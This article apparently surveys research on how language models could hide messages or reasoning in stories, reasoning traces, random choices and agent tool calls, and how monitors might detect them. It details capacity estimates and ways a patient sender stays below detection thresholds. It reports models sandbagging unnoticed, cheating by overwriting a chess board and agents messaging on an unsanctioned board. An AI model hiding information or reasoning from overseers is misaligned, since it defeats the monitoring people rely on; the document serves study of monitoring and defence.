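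The choice of ideas matters more if someone is going to alter the text, because a paraphrase may replace most of the words and leave the plot alone. Bai and colleagues report that information carried by the choice of content survives changes to the text better than information carried by individual tokens. Names, places and objects fall somewhere in between. A paraphraser would probably keep a character's name, but aligned models are poor at choosing names at random, which may limit how much information a name can hide.

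### How the prompt changes the room

A detailed request fixes some of the model's choices in advance. If the user specifies the keeper's name, the storm and the ending, the model can't use those details to carry a message. However, more detail did not consistently lower entropy when Yang and colleagues gave models progressively longer extracts from story plots and news articles. Longer extracts generally lowered the branching factor for news, but the direction of the effect varied across tasks and models.

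In one task, the models had to write about a topic without using certain words, and banning more words sometimes raised the branching factor. Yang and colleagues suggest that negative instructions are harder to process. If so, some of the added entropy comes from uncertainty about what the instructions allow. A sender using that entropy to hide information would risk including a banned word, which is one of the few mistakes a monitor can find automatically.

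Asking a model to adopt a persona can also make its answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt on 12 topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, one measure of how many independent ways a single model's answers differed rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%.

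The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, about a quarter of a bit, and the change was not statistically significant. Most of the extra variety may therefore be in wording and imagery. The poet's answers were also the shortest, at about three quarters of the usual length, so entropy per token would have to rise by 35% to keep total entropy the same. The study did not measure entropy per token.

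Other personas probably lower the figure. Asking for the tone of an insurance letter, for example, rules out most of what a poet might write. Some instructions may have very little effect, since Thennal D K and Hatzel found that neither telling models what to avoid nor changing the temperature made their plots much more varied. The continuations that Li and colleagues studied also suggest that a tuned model tends to return to its own style even when a story opens in a very different one.

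### Hiding a text in another of the same length

Norelli and Bronstein (2025) showed in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* that an ordinary-looking text can carry a completely different text with the same number of tokens. They used open models small enough to run on a laptop. In one example, a recipe for roast boar conceals a political attack on Julius Caesar.

The result depends on the sender controlling every output token. The sender and receiver must also share a secret prompt and use exactly the same model, on systems whose calculations agree closely enough to give identical results. The hidden text must be fairly predictable too. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a random 32-character code, the cover text turned into broken English.

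Entropy explains the last condition. A model can predict much of an ordinary paragraph, so the paragraph contains far less information than its length suggests. The random code contains 128 bits, and no part of it helps a model predict the rest. Hiding it, like hiding any 128-bit key, would take about 115 tokens of story, several times the length of the code.

The result doesn't break the entropy limit either, because the covers don't quite keep the usual statistics of the model's text. The researchers hid three Reddit posts, each in 100 different covers. All the covers were about as plausible as real posts, according to a language model, but on average they were less probable than the posts they concealed.

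Only an attacker who runs the server could meet all these conditions, and a fixed-seed check could reveal the attack. The equal-length result is therefore weak evidence of what a deployed assistant could do on its own. However, researchers have trained one model to carry about 1.8 bits per token.

### What odd wording can reveal

Monitors can't check a suspicious detail in a story against an original text, as they can with a translation. If a lighthouse keeper in a story polishes a trumpet during a storm, the trumpet might encode something, the user might have asked for startling imagery, or the sampler might have drawn an unlikely word.

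Unlikely words are common in stories that contain no hidden message. Suppose one position in ten allows an odd word, and the sampler picks it 2% of the time. About 74% of 667-token stories would then contain at least one odd word, and a monitor that treated every odd word as a warning would flag all of them.

Checking the text as a whole helps only with crude cases. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) shows that the entropy of coherent text tends to stay within a typical band, falling below it when a model starts repeating itself and rising above it when the text turns to gibberish. A monitor could use this to catch the broken English that hid the random code. Norelli and Bronstein's better covers would be much harder to catch, because real posts vary widely in how probable they are.

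A monitor gets much stronger evidence by combining many texts. Suppose a model's stories normally average 1.12 bits of surprise per token, a measure of how improbable the chosen tokens were, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between stories. A sender's stories average 1.17. A single story at 1.17 is only half a standard deviation above normal, well within ordinary variation. But the average of 100 stories has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the same excess is five standard deviations and almost certainly not chance.

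Models tend to repeat the same ideas, which makes this kind of test easier. If a model uses a river in 80% of its metaphors for time, 100 such metaphors should include about 80 rivers, with a standard deviation of 4. A sender who hid one bit in each metaphor by choosing evenly between a river and a thief would produce only about 50 rivers. A writer with less predictable habits could hide the same bit with less risk of detection.

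The monitor needs a baseline of stories written for the same prompts. Otherwise, a run of requests for startling poetry could look like hidden messages. If the concern is an attacker on the server, a trusted copy of the model can supply the normal stories. If the concern is the model itself, the copy may hide messages too, and the two sets of stories would match. In that case, the monitor could compare stories written with and without the sensitive information in the prompt, though this wouldn't help with information stored in the weights.

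A patient sender can also force the monitor to collect many more stories. If the excess is 0.005 bits per token instead of 0.05, the monitor needs 10,000 stories, all from the same sender, to reach the same five standard deviations.

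## The model's own reasoning trace

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of trace before a one-sentence answer. Most of those tokens are more predictable than the tokens of an ordinary reply, so each leaves less room to hide information. But the trace can be a hundred times as long as the answer, and these small amounts of room add up.

### Less choice per token, many more tokens

Yang and colleagues compared two distilled Llama models with ordinary aligned Llama models of the same sizes. DeepSeek had trained the distilled models to imitate the traces of its larger reasoning model, R1. The branching factor usually falls as a text goes on, so a trace might have a low average simply because it is long. To account for this, the researchers cut the responses to equal lengths. On exam questions, the distilled models had a lower branching factor at every length, even among the earliest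 tokens.

A separate test on science and maths questions gives figures for whole responses, at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Branching factor | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 8 billion parameters | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary aligned, 8 billion | 1.31 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, 70 billion | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary aligned, 70 billion | 1.28 | 0.36 |

At these rates, a trace needs to be only 19% to 30% longer than an ordinary response to have the same entropy, and traces are usually much longer than that. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, the total is

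$$10{,}000 \times \log_2 1.23 \approx 3{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

That is enough for 23 cryptographic keys of 128 bits. A 300-token reply from the larger ordinary model has room for about 107 bits, which is not quite enough for one key.

A tuned model's story, at 1.12 bits per token, would reach 3,000 bits in about 2,000 words. The story seems to have nearly four times as many bits per token as the trace, but Yang and colleagues sampled the stories at a temperature of 1.0, so the real gap is probably smaller.

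### Where the choices are

The 3,000 bits are spread unevenly through the trace. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had the open model Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, at a temperature of 1.0, and measured the entropy at each of more than a million tokens. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had more than 0.672. If these figures are in nats, as is usual in machine learning, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two options.

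In a 10,000-token trace with the same pattern, the 5,000 most predictable tokens would have less than 75 bits of entropy in total, and the 2,000 least predictable would have at least 1,900.

Wang and colleagues call these high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. Typical examples are "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The lowest-entropy tokens mostly finish something already begun, such as a word or a mathematical expression. After writing "the square root of 144 is", the model has practically no choice but to write "12", but it can then check the result, move on or try another method.

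Lowering the temperature only at forking tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it only at the other tokens. Raising it at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense. The model seems to need some variety at the forks and precision elsewhere.

However, most high-entropy tokens don't change the plan. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy and found that fewer than one in ten did any planning. Many of the rest only varied the phrasing or the details of a calculation. Much of the freedom in a trace is therefore in wording, such as the choice between "but" and "however", which a paraphrase could change without changing the argument.

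Training for reasoning mostly preserves the positions where a model is most uncertain about the next token. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and compared the 20% of token positions with the highest entropy before and after training. About 87% of the positions matched. A monitor with access to the model's probabilities could find these positions and concentrate on them.

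The start of a trace varies very little in some models. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found that the probability of the first word being "Okay" was 99.89% for Qwen3-32B and 99.52% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. "Alright" accounted for nearly all the remainder. The choice of first word therefore has about 0.01 bits of entropy in Qwen3-32B and 0.04 in OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. GLM-5.2, a much larger model from 2026, varied more, though 78% of its traces began with "The question".

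Van Deventer and colleagues could not measure GLM-5.2's entropy because its provider doesn't release the probabilities of trace tokens. This makes it hard to update the 3,000-bit estimate, which comes from small distilled models that are nearly two years old.

### Why a model can use only part of this

An attacker who controls the sampler could come close to the full 3,000 bits, but the model itself can only shift the probabilities.

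Suppose a trace contains 2,000 forking tokens, and each is an even choice between two words. The model tries to signal one bit at each fork by favouring one of the words, but the sampler sometimes draws the other. If the model can raise its preferred word to a probability $p$, the most information that can get through at each fork is

$$1 - \left[-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]$$

| Probability of the preferred word | Bits per fork | Maximum for 2,000 forks |
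|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 58 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 377 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1,062 |
| 100% | 1 | 2,000 |

A model that could move the probabilities only from 50% to 60% could not send a 128-bit key in the whole trace, even with perfect error correction. These figures also overstate the capacity, because they assume that either word would serve the reasoning equally well. At some forks one word leads to the solution and the other to a dead end, so a model that chose words there to encode a hidden message would get more answers wrong.

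### How far models control their traces

In the table, usable capacity depends on how strongly a model can shift its own probabilities. Tests of whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning traces give some indirect evidence about this ability.

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions in maths, science and common sense. Each question came with one of six instructions about the trace, such as to reason in Hindi, stay under a word limit or use no commas, and software checked whether the trace complied. On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the answer. For the largest Qwen model, the rates were 25.0% and 78.7%.

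How often models complied depended heavily on the type of instruction. Every model reasoned in the requested language at least 27% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 always did, but no model produced a trace in capital letters or in JSON, a standard data format. Some of the successes were luck, because the researchers set each word limit so that a fifth of a model's ordinary traces would already satisfy it.

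Control over the trace was weaker on harder questions. For the largest Qwen model, the correlation between accuracy and control over the trace was 0.86, though this rests on only five sets of questions. Its control over answers seems to have fallen as well, since the gap between its control over answers and over traces was 70 percentage points on school maths but 26 on AIME problems.

Longer traces might explain part of this decline. Harder problems usually need more reasoning, and a longer trace gives the model more chances to break a strict rule. If a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using a forbidden comma at each token, 90% of its 100-token traces would be free of commas, but only 37% of its 1,000-token traces would be. The score would fall even though the model's control at each token stayed the same. Kwon and colleagues didn't separate length from difficulty, so their results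 don't show which mattered more.

But length can't be the main explanation for every failure. Van Deventer and colleagues gave partial credit for partly compliant traces and found that more than 63% of the traces scoring below a half broke the instruction at the first token. Compliance across their eight tasks averaged 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for OLMo. GLM-5.2, whose openings varied more, reached 50%.

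The instructions made a compliant first token more likely in every case the researchers examined in Qwen and OLMo, but its average probability stayed below 0.25%. When the researchers changed how traces began, the models complied much more often. Low scores may therefore partly reflect difficulty starting a trace as instructed, which a model wouldn't need to do to hide information in the middle of one.

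Across 12 models, those that were good at adding markers to a trace or changing its style tended to be good at similar tasks, but they were often worse at suppression, such as leaving out a given word. Hiding a message in a trace's wording depends more on being able to add or rearrange things. Leaving out an incriminating step is closer to suppression, and it requires no spare room.

Recent models do much better on these tests. According to the news site Forkast, the score for controlling the trace rose from 16.1% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, so any safety margin based on the 2025 average of 15.6% is out of date. The score doesn't measure how much of the entropy Astra can use, because writing in a requested style is very different from hiding a password in the choice of words.

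### The case for longer traces

Much of the research on monitoring suggests that longer traces are safer, even if they leave more room for hidden information. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring depends on the model's reasoning appearing in the trace, in a form the monitor can read, whenever the model needs that reasoning to carry out a harmful action. A model that must write down 50 steps to plan a fraud gives the monitor 50 chances to notice. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning.

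Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tested what happens when traces get shorter. They trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B to reach correct answers with less reasoning. Another model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning behind the answer the trace contained. The researchers combined the two ratings into one score.

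| Questions | Before shortening | After 200 training steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | −8% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.63 | −6% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | −2% |

The score fell on all three sets, and most on the graduate-level science. The researchers then recovered part of the loss by further training the model with shortened traces, rewarding traces that were informative about the output. On GPQA-Diamond, this recovered 56% of the loss in the score and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. The score evidently depends on what the traces contain as well as how long they are.

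These ratings also don't detect hidden messages. A trace can explain every step of a calculation and score a perfect 4 while encoding a password in its choices between "but" and "however".

### When length doesn't help

Other experiments suggest a weaker link between length and monitorability. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a small reasoning model on maths with different limits on response length. They put hints in test questions and asked a monitor to tell from the trace whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly clears.

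| Test questions | Limit of 4,096 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Science | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| General | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The model trained with the longer limit was harder to monitor on all four kinds of question. Neither average is impressive, since a monitor that tossed a coin would score 0.25. A monitor that was right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer would score 0.36, and one that was right 54% of the time would score 0.29. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the longer limit encouraged rambling, repetitive reasoning.

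They also found that versions of a model with lower entropy were usually easier to monitor. On medical questions, the correlation between entropy and the monitoring score was −0.82 for the small model. This fits the idea that a trace is harder to monitor when the model has more freedom in how it writes it, although the monitor's task was to detect the influence of a hint, not a hidden message.

In tests that gave models hints, reasoning was less monitorable on harder questions, which seems to contradict the finding that hard tasks force models to write out their reasoning. The hints probably explain the difference, because when a question is beyond a model's ability, the model can copy the hinted answer without working anything out.

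The task may matter more than the form of the reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, ran a similar test with a one-billion-parameter model on school maths and common-sense questions. When the model copied a hint in maths, the copying was often detectable because the working didn't match the answer. For example, if the working comes to 50 days and the answer is 60, the 60 must have come from somewhere else. Monitors that read the trace did better than monitors that saw only the answer, but the advantage was smaller on common-sense questions, where several arguments can plausibly support the same answer. Open-ended tasks make it easier for a model to disguise the reason for its answer, much as they make it easier for a sender to disguise a message.

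*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that longer traces are generally easier to monitor, and reports an exception. DiffusionGemma, which writes text in blocks instead of one token at a time, produced shorter traces than the corresponding Gemma model in every monitoring test but was about equally easy to monitor.

GPT-6 Astra is a more important exception because people now use it widely. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "across most output token lengths". A monitor therefore tends to learn less from an Astra trace than from a Sol trace of the same length. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its trace and that, when testers pushed it to evade detection, it could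 deliberately underperform in tests without the monitor noticing.

OpenAI suggests that this risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since it has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning in unrelated text. Even if that is right, hidden messages remain a concern, because a model can pass them on without working anything out.

### How the two arguments fit together

A longer reasoning trace can increase both its capacity to hide information and its monitorability. Capacity depends on how many choices the model has in writing the trace, and monitorability depends on whether the trace contains the reasoning behind an action. Suppose a model is choosing a supplier for a hospital while secretly passing on a password from earlier in the conversation. A longer trace shows more of the comparison between suppliers, so a monitor is more likely to notice if the model favours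 one for a bad reason. It also has more places to hide the password, and checking the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

Monitoring also needs some entropy in the trace. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained their model to increase the information a trace gives about the output beyond what the prompt gives. This information cannot exceed the entropy of the trace. A trace with no free choices would leave no room to hide anything, but it would also add no information for a monitor that already had the model's probabilities. The aim should therefore be to remove choices of wording and keep the choices that reveal how the model reached its answer.

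An experiment could show which effect is larger by comparing short and long traces on the same tasks, and recording both how often a monitor found the real reason for an action and how many hidden bits the model got past it. If the model is an inexact sender and the square root law holds, a trace four times as long would carry only twice as many hidden bits. The extra length would then be worth allowing if most of it was reasoning the task required. If it was mostly padding, the monitor would gain almost nothing, and the model would still have the extra room to hide information.

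## Tasks full of arbitrary choices, including long agent jobs

Many tasks require decisions whose outcome hardly matters. For example, an agent that has to check 30 files must choose which one to open first. A bit of entropy in an arbitrary choice like this can carry as much hidden information as a bit in the wording of a trace, but models seem to use it much more easily.

### Three cover tasks compared

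The most direct evidence comes from Schulz and colleagues, who tested how well models could hide information in three kinds of ordinary answer. The models answered real questions that people had sent to chatbots, worked through short maths word problems, and attempted a knapsack problem, which means finding the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. For the knapsack problem, the prompt told the models to try random packings and keep the best. Nothing determines which packings to try, whereas the working for a word problem has to follow from the problem.

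The researchers tested hidden messages by giving the model a list of values to conceal, and hidden reasoning by making it work out the values as it wrote. For example, it might have to track a ball under five cups as the cups changed places, and conceal the ball's position after every move. For comparison, they also let models write this working in an obvious code, with no ordinary answer around it. GPT-5-mini acted as the monitor and rated how suspicious each answer looked. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning traces, so poor control over a trace couldn't explain a failure.

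| How the researchers elicited it | Hidden messages | Hidden reasoning in chat answers or word problems | Hidden reasoning in knapsack answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and worked examples | Several models succeeded without looking suspicious | No reliable gain | GPT-5.5 succeeded, eight other models failed |
| Reinforcement learning | Near-perfect after about 100 steps | 69% of values correct after 760 steps (guessing gives 50%) | 100% after about 20 steps |
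| Training on finished examples | 95% after 300 to 2,100 steps | 2.4 to 20 times as many steps, or never | 99% after 50 steps |

GPT-5.5 gave the clearest result. It had to track a value that could switch between 0 and 1 over 24 steps. With no written working, it got the final value right 46% of the time, no better than chance. When it could hide the working in its packings, its accuracy rose to 92%.

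In the failed attempts, the first few hidden values were usually correct and the rest were guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down as a hidden message. To check that the successful models used their hidden working, the researchers changed one value in it and let the model continue. In the two knapsack models that had learned through reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values reflected the error.

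Real training would rarely reward a model for each hidden step. In one version of the knapsack test, the researchers therefore told models how to hide their working but rewarded only the final value and a low suspicion rating. A model with 35 billion parameters learned nothing in 40 training steps. One with 397 billion reached 100% by step 30 and filled in the hidden working without any reward for it, though its answers still looked fairly suspicious, with an average rating of 5.2 out of 10.

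Hidden reasoning can also appear suddenly. One model, training on word problems, got its first complete sequence right at step 4,300, and its accuracy was still below 10% at about step 9,500. Within another 900 steps it had passed 90%. A developer who tested the model halfway through would have found almost no sign of this ability.

### Why arbitrary choices might be easier to use

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. To hide reasoning in a word problem, it has to read back the last hidden value, work out the next one, conceal it and continue solving the word problem, all within the computation for one token. Schulz and colleagues suggest that this is too much to do at once. An arbitrary choice reduces the work because the model doesn't have to reason about the visible task at that point.

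The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, and two others are possible. Knapsack answers are very repetitive, which may help a model keep its place in the hidden calculation. The method of hiding also changed with the task. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving models a repetitive task with no free choices and a varied one with many.

Greater entropy is probably not the explanation. GPT-5.5 had to make 24 packings from five items, with 32 possible packings each time. Choosing them at random would give the answer 120 bits of entropy, while a 500-token chat answer with a branching factor of 1.2 has about 130 bits.

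The models also hid very little information in these experiments. The sequences had 5 to 24 values, and the longest carried 24 bits, so a 128-bit key would take six such answers. The hidden calculations were far simpler than planning a theft or an escape from a server. Schulz and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models could learn, since real training would not teach the behaviour so directly.

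But the researchers list two reasons why the limit could be too low. Their hiding methods may have been unusually hard to learn, and they could afford reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models. The leading models, which did not include GPT-6 Astra, received only instructions and examples. The monitor was weaker than it could have been because it was given no description of the hiding method. With one, it could have read many of the hidden values directly.

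### How random a model's choices are

The answer to a request for a random number between 1 and 100 could carry up to 6.6 bits of hidden information, but aligned models leave most of that capacity unused. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, several requests of this kind, 200 times each.

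| Request | Favourite answer | Bits if truly random | Most bits possible with this favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 (78%) | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 (97%) | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Letter of the alphabet | G (47%) | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Coin toss | Heads (85%) | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes all other answers are equally likely, so the real figures are probably lower. When the researchers ruled out 42, the model gave 37 in 52% of its replies. Five other model families also gave certain answers more often than others.

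Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. On some requests, the top answer was so much more likely than the alternatives that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the provider's maximum is 2.

Much of the bias in models' arbitrary choices comes from alignment training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama-3.1 for a random number from 0 to 10. The base models chose fairly evenly, while the aligned versions strongly favoured 7. Jang and colleagues tracked OLMo-2 through training and found that its choices moved further from the requested probabilities at every stage after the base model.

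Newer models have the same weakness. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, on 15 probability distributions. They asked for one number at a time in 1,000 separate requests, then checked whether the results fitted the distribution. Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15. When they asked for all 1,000 numbers in one response, the best model passed 40% of the tests and the median pass rate was 7%.

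When a model writes many numbers in one response, it can use the earlier ones to spread out the later ones, but it tends to spread them too evenly. West and Potts asked models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10. Truly random sequences most often contain three repeats, while the aligned models' sequences most often contained none. Ten independent random choices would have 34.6 bits of entropy, compared with at most 25.2 for a sequence that never repeats a number.

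These habits make a careless sender easy to catch. If GPT-4o normally picks 7 in 97% of its replies, only about one pair of consecutive replies in 1,100 should contain no 7. A sender who used all ten numbers equally often would produce such a pair 81% of the time. The monitor would need to know the particular model's habits, but these are distinctive enough that *FLIPS* uses models' pseudo-random sequences as fingerprints.

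The test is less useful if the model has a source of randomness. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) cites a finding that leading models can use a random seed in the prompt to make choices with the right probabilities, even though they sample badly on their own. An even spread of numbers would then not be a sign of hidden information. Developers who need reliable statistics usually have the model write a program that calls a random-number generator, so the model doesn't choose the numbers unless it alters the output.

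### Unordered lists and synthetic data

A model can hide more information in the order of a list than in its contents. Ten items can appear in 3.6 million orders, which gives 21.8 bits if all the orders are equally likely, and 35 items give enough bits for a 128-bit key. But a model listing European cities is unlikely to use every order equally often. It will probably start with London or Paris, or go alphabetically, and a list that starts with Tallinn and Porto might look odd if the model has never started that way.

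Synthetic training data, which one model writes for another to learn from, contains many arbitrary choices. The writer has to invent names, pick quantities and order examples, and few people read the result closely. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. An even spread would have 2,000 bits of entropy per set, but the models strongly preferred certain positions, which reduced the entropy.

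### Preferences that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that synthetic data could pass a preference from one model to another even when it consisted only of numbers, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short sequences such as 192, 437, 362. They discard any reply containing anything but numbers in the requested format. A student model trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction about owls, and then often names the owl as its favourite animal.

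As with the judges and paraphrasers, nobody is trying to send a message. The instruction about owls slightly changes the probability of some numbers, and the student learns from this change during training. The effect also uses very little of the available room. If the data contained 10,000 sequences of ten random three-digit numbers, it would have about a million bits of entropy, while identifying the preferred animal among 16 equally likely ones takes only 4 bits.

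In the original experiments, this worked only if both models came from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and much of the effect on unrelated text depends on details of the teacher model. This explanation fits the paper's finding that preferences for raccoons and giraffes did not transfer, because pushing the model in those directions had little effect on its stated preference.

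Later work suggests that a shared base model makes transfer much stronger but isn't essential. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small open models whose starting weights and training data could be compared. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase in that group was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19% of students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

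Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights instead of changing all of a model's weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its replies with the system prompt it had trained with, but in 13% without a system prompt.

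Calling the effect an "artifact" now looks too strong. Feng and colleagues tuned the training separately for each setting and found that full training could also pass on a preference, but needed far more data. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student given full training named the cat 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest add-on. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full training. The dependence on context is harder to dismiss. Because of it, a test with the wrong system prompt could miss a preference the student has acquired.

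It is also unclear which numbers carry the preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the effect depends on a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have written different tokens. Ignoring those positions during training removes most of the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect, so a monitor might have detected the preference from simple counts. In OLMo, they kept only 5% to 36%, and similar earlier experiments on aligned models had found almost no effect.

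Traits more worrying than a love of owls can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with those names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game by methods such as overwriting the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

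Those students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which reveal far more than the one token sampled. A version of the French experiment with only the written numbers used 4.5 million sequences, compared with 90,000 for the version with probabilities. Someone who can read only the teacher's text therefore receives a much weaker signal than the main results suggest.

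### How small choices add up in agent jobs

An agent may make thousands of tool calls in one job, and many of them involve an arbitrary choice. For example, an agent looking for the cause of a billing error might make 2,000 calls, and it has to decide which of two relevant files to open first, how many lines to read and what to call a temporary folder.

| Choice | Assumption | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
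| Which file to open next | 500 even choices between two files | 500 |
| How many lines to read | 500 choices, with one value used 90% of the time and another 10% | 235 |
| Names of temporary files | 50 files, each with four equally likely names | 100 |
| Wording of searches | 300 searches of 8 tokens, at a branching factor of 1.2 | 631 |

These choices add up to nearly 1,500 bits, enough for 11 cryptographic keys, though no single tool call contributes more than a few bits. The real figure could be much lower. An agent that always opens files in the order the folder lists them has no choice about their order, and an agent that writes a short program to search every file at once replaces hundreds of decisions with one.

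The agent's reasoning would have far more entropy than its tool calls. If the agent writes 100 tokens of reasoning before each call, at the 0.3 bits per token of the distilled reasoning models, its traces have 60,000 bits. But the experiments of Schulz and colleagues suggest that the 1,500 bits in the tool calls may be easier to use, especially for hidden reasoning, since many of the choices require little thought. They note that realistic agent transcripts are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code, and recommend that monitors pay particular attention to these choices.

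File names and folders can also outlast the conversation. Software that runs agents often shortens or discards old text when a job gets too long for the model to read, but a file the agent created on the first day is still there on the third, along with any information in its name. Other agents on the same project may read it too.

If the square root law applies to agents, longer jobs help a careful sender less than the totals imply, because the monitor also gets more evidence. If an agent normally opens the older of two files 70% of the time, it should open the older one in about 350 of 500 choices, with a standard deviation of 10. If it hid one bit in each choice, that count would drop to about 250, an unmistakable difference. After ten choices, the expected count would be seven normally and five with hidden bits, and the monitor could conclude very little.

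Agents can sometimes communicate without hiding information in their style. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

### What unexpected feedback does

A model usually becomes more predictable as it continues its own text, but an agent keeps receiving text that it didn't write. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such text with short scenarios about a chess endgame, a warehouse robot, a faulty program and a rescue drone. Each prompt described a task, the current situation and a partial plan, then gave one message from the environment. The robot's plan was to carry a fragile package down a corridor.

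The control message reported normal progress. Another message reported that a cart was blocking the corridor and the robot's grip was unstable, and another was a string of random characters. Both the bad news and the random characters raised the branching factor of the model's next step above the control. The increase was largest in less aligned models and close to zero in some heavily aligned ones.

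Measurements during real tool use mostly agree. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and that search results raised it more than Python output did. *ProCredit* (2026) measured entropy over the first 120 tokens after a tool's reply. In a nine-billion-parameter model, errors raised entropy early on, but it returned towards its usual level by the end.

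Even a brief rise in entropy after each tool result could matter over a long job. If every result added 0.2 bits per token for the next 50 tokens, 2,000 results would add 20,000 bits. The rise may not be that regular, though. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared agent programs running the same model and found that the pattern depended on the program. Entropy peaked at the first tool call and then fell with one program, while with another it rose in failed attempts until about the fourth call. These jobs were also far too short to show what happens after thousands of calls.

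A model may be able to use little of this extra entropy. When the robot finds its corridor blocked, it must wait, turn back or put the package down, and some of those choices could break the package. A model that made these choices to encode a hidden message would do the job worse. Hiding information in the name of the incident report that the robot files afterwards would be much safer, even if the name can carry only a couple of bits.

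Unexpected feedback also makes the monitor's comparison harder. The monitor needs other runs with the same obstacle at the same point to learn how an agent normally behaves after meeting a blocked corridor. A complete record of the tools' replies would let it rerun the agent from that point many times and see which choices vary. Without that record, it would have to compare the agent's behaviour with jobs in which nothing went wrong, and it could mistake an honest change of plan for a hidden message.

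## Ways to reduce the room: rewriting, fixed formats and checks on sampling

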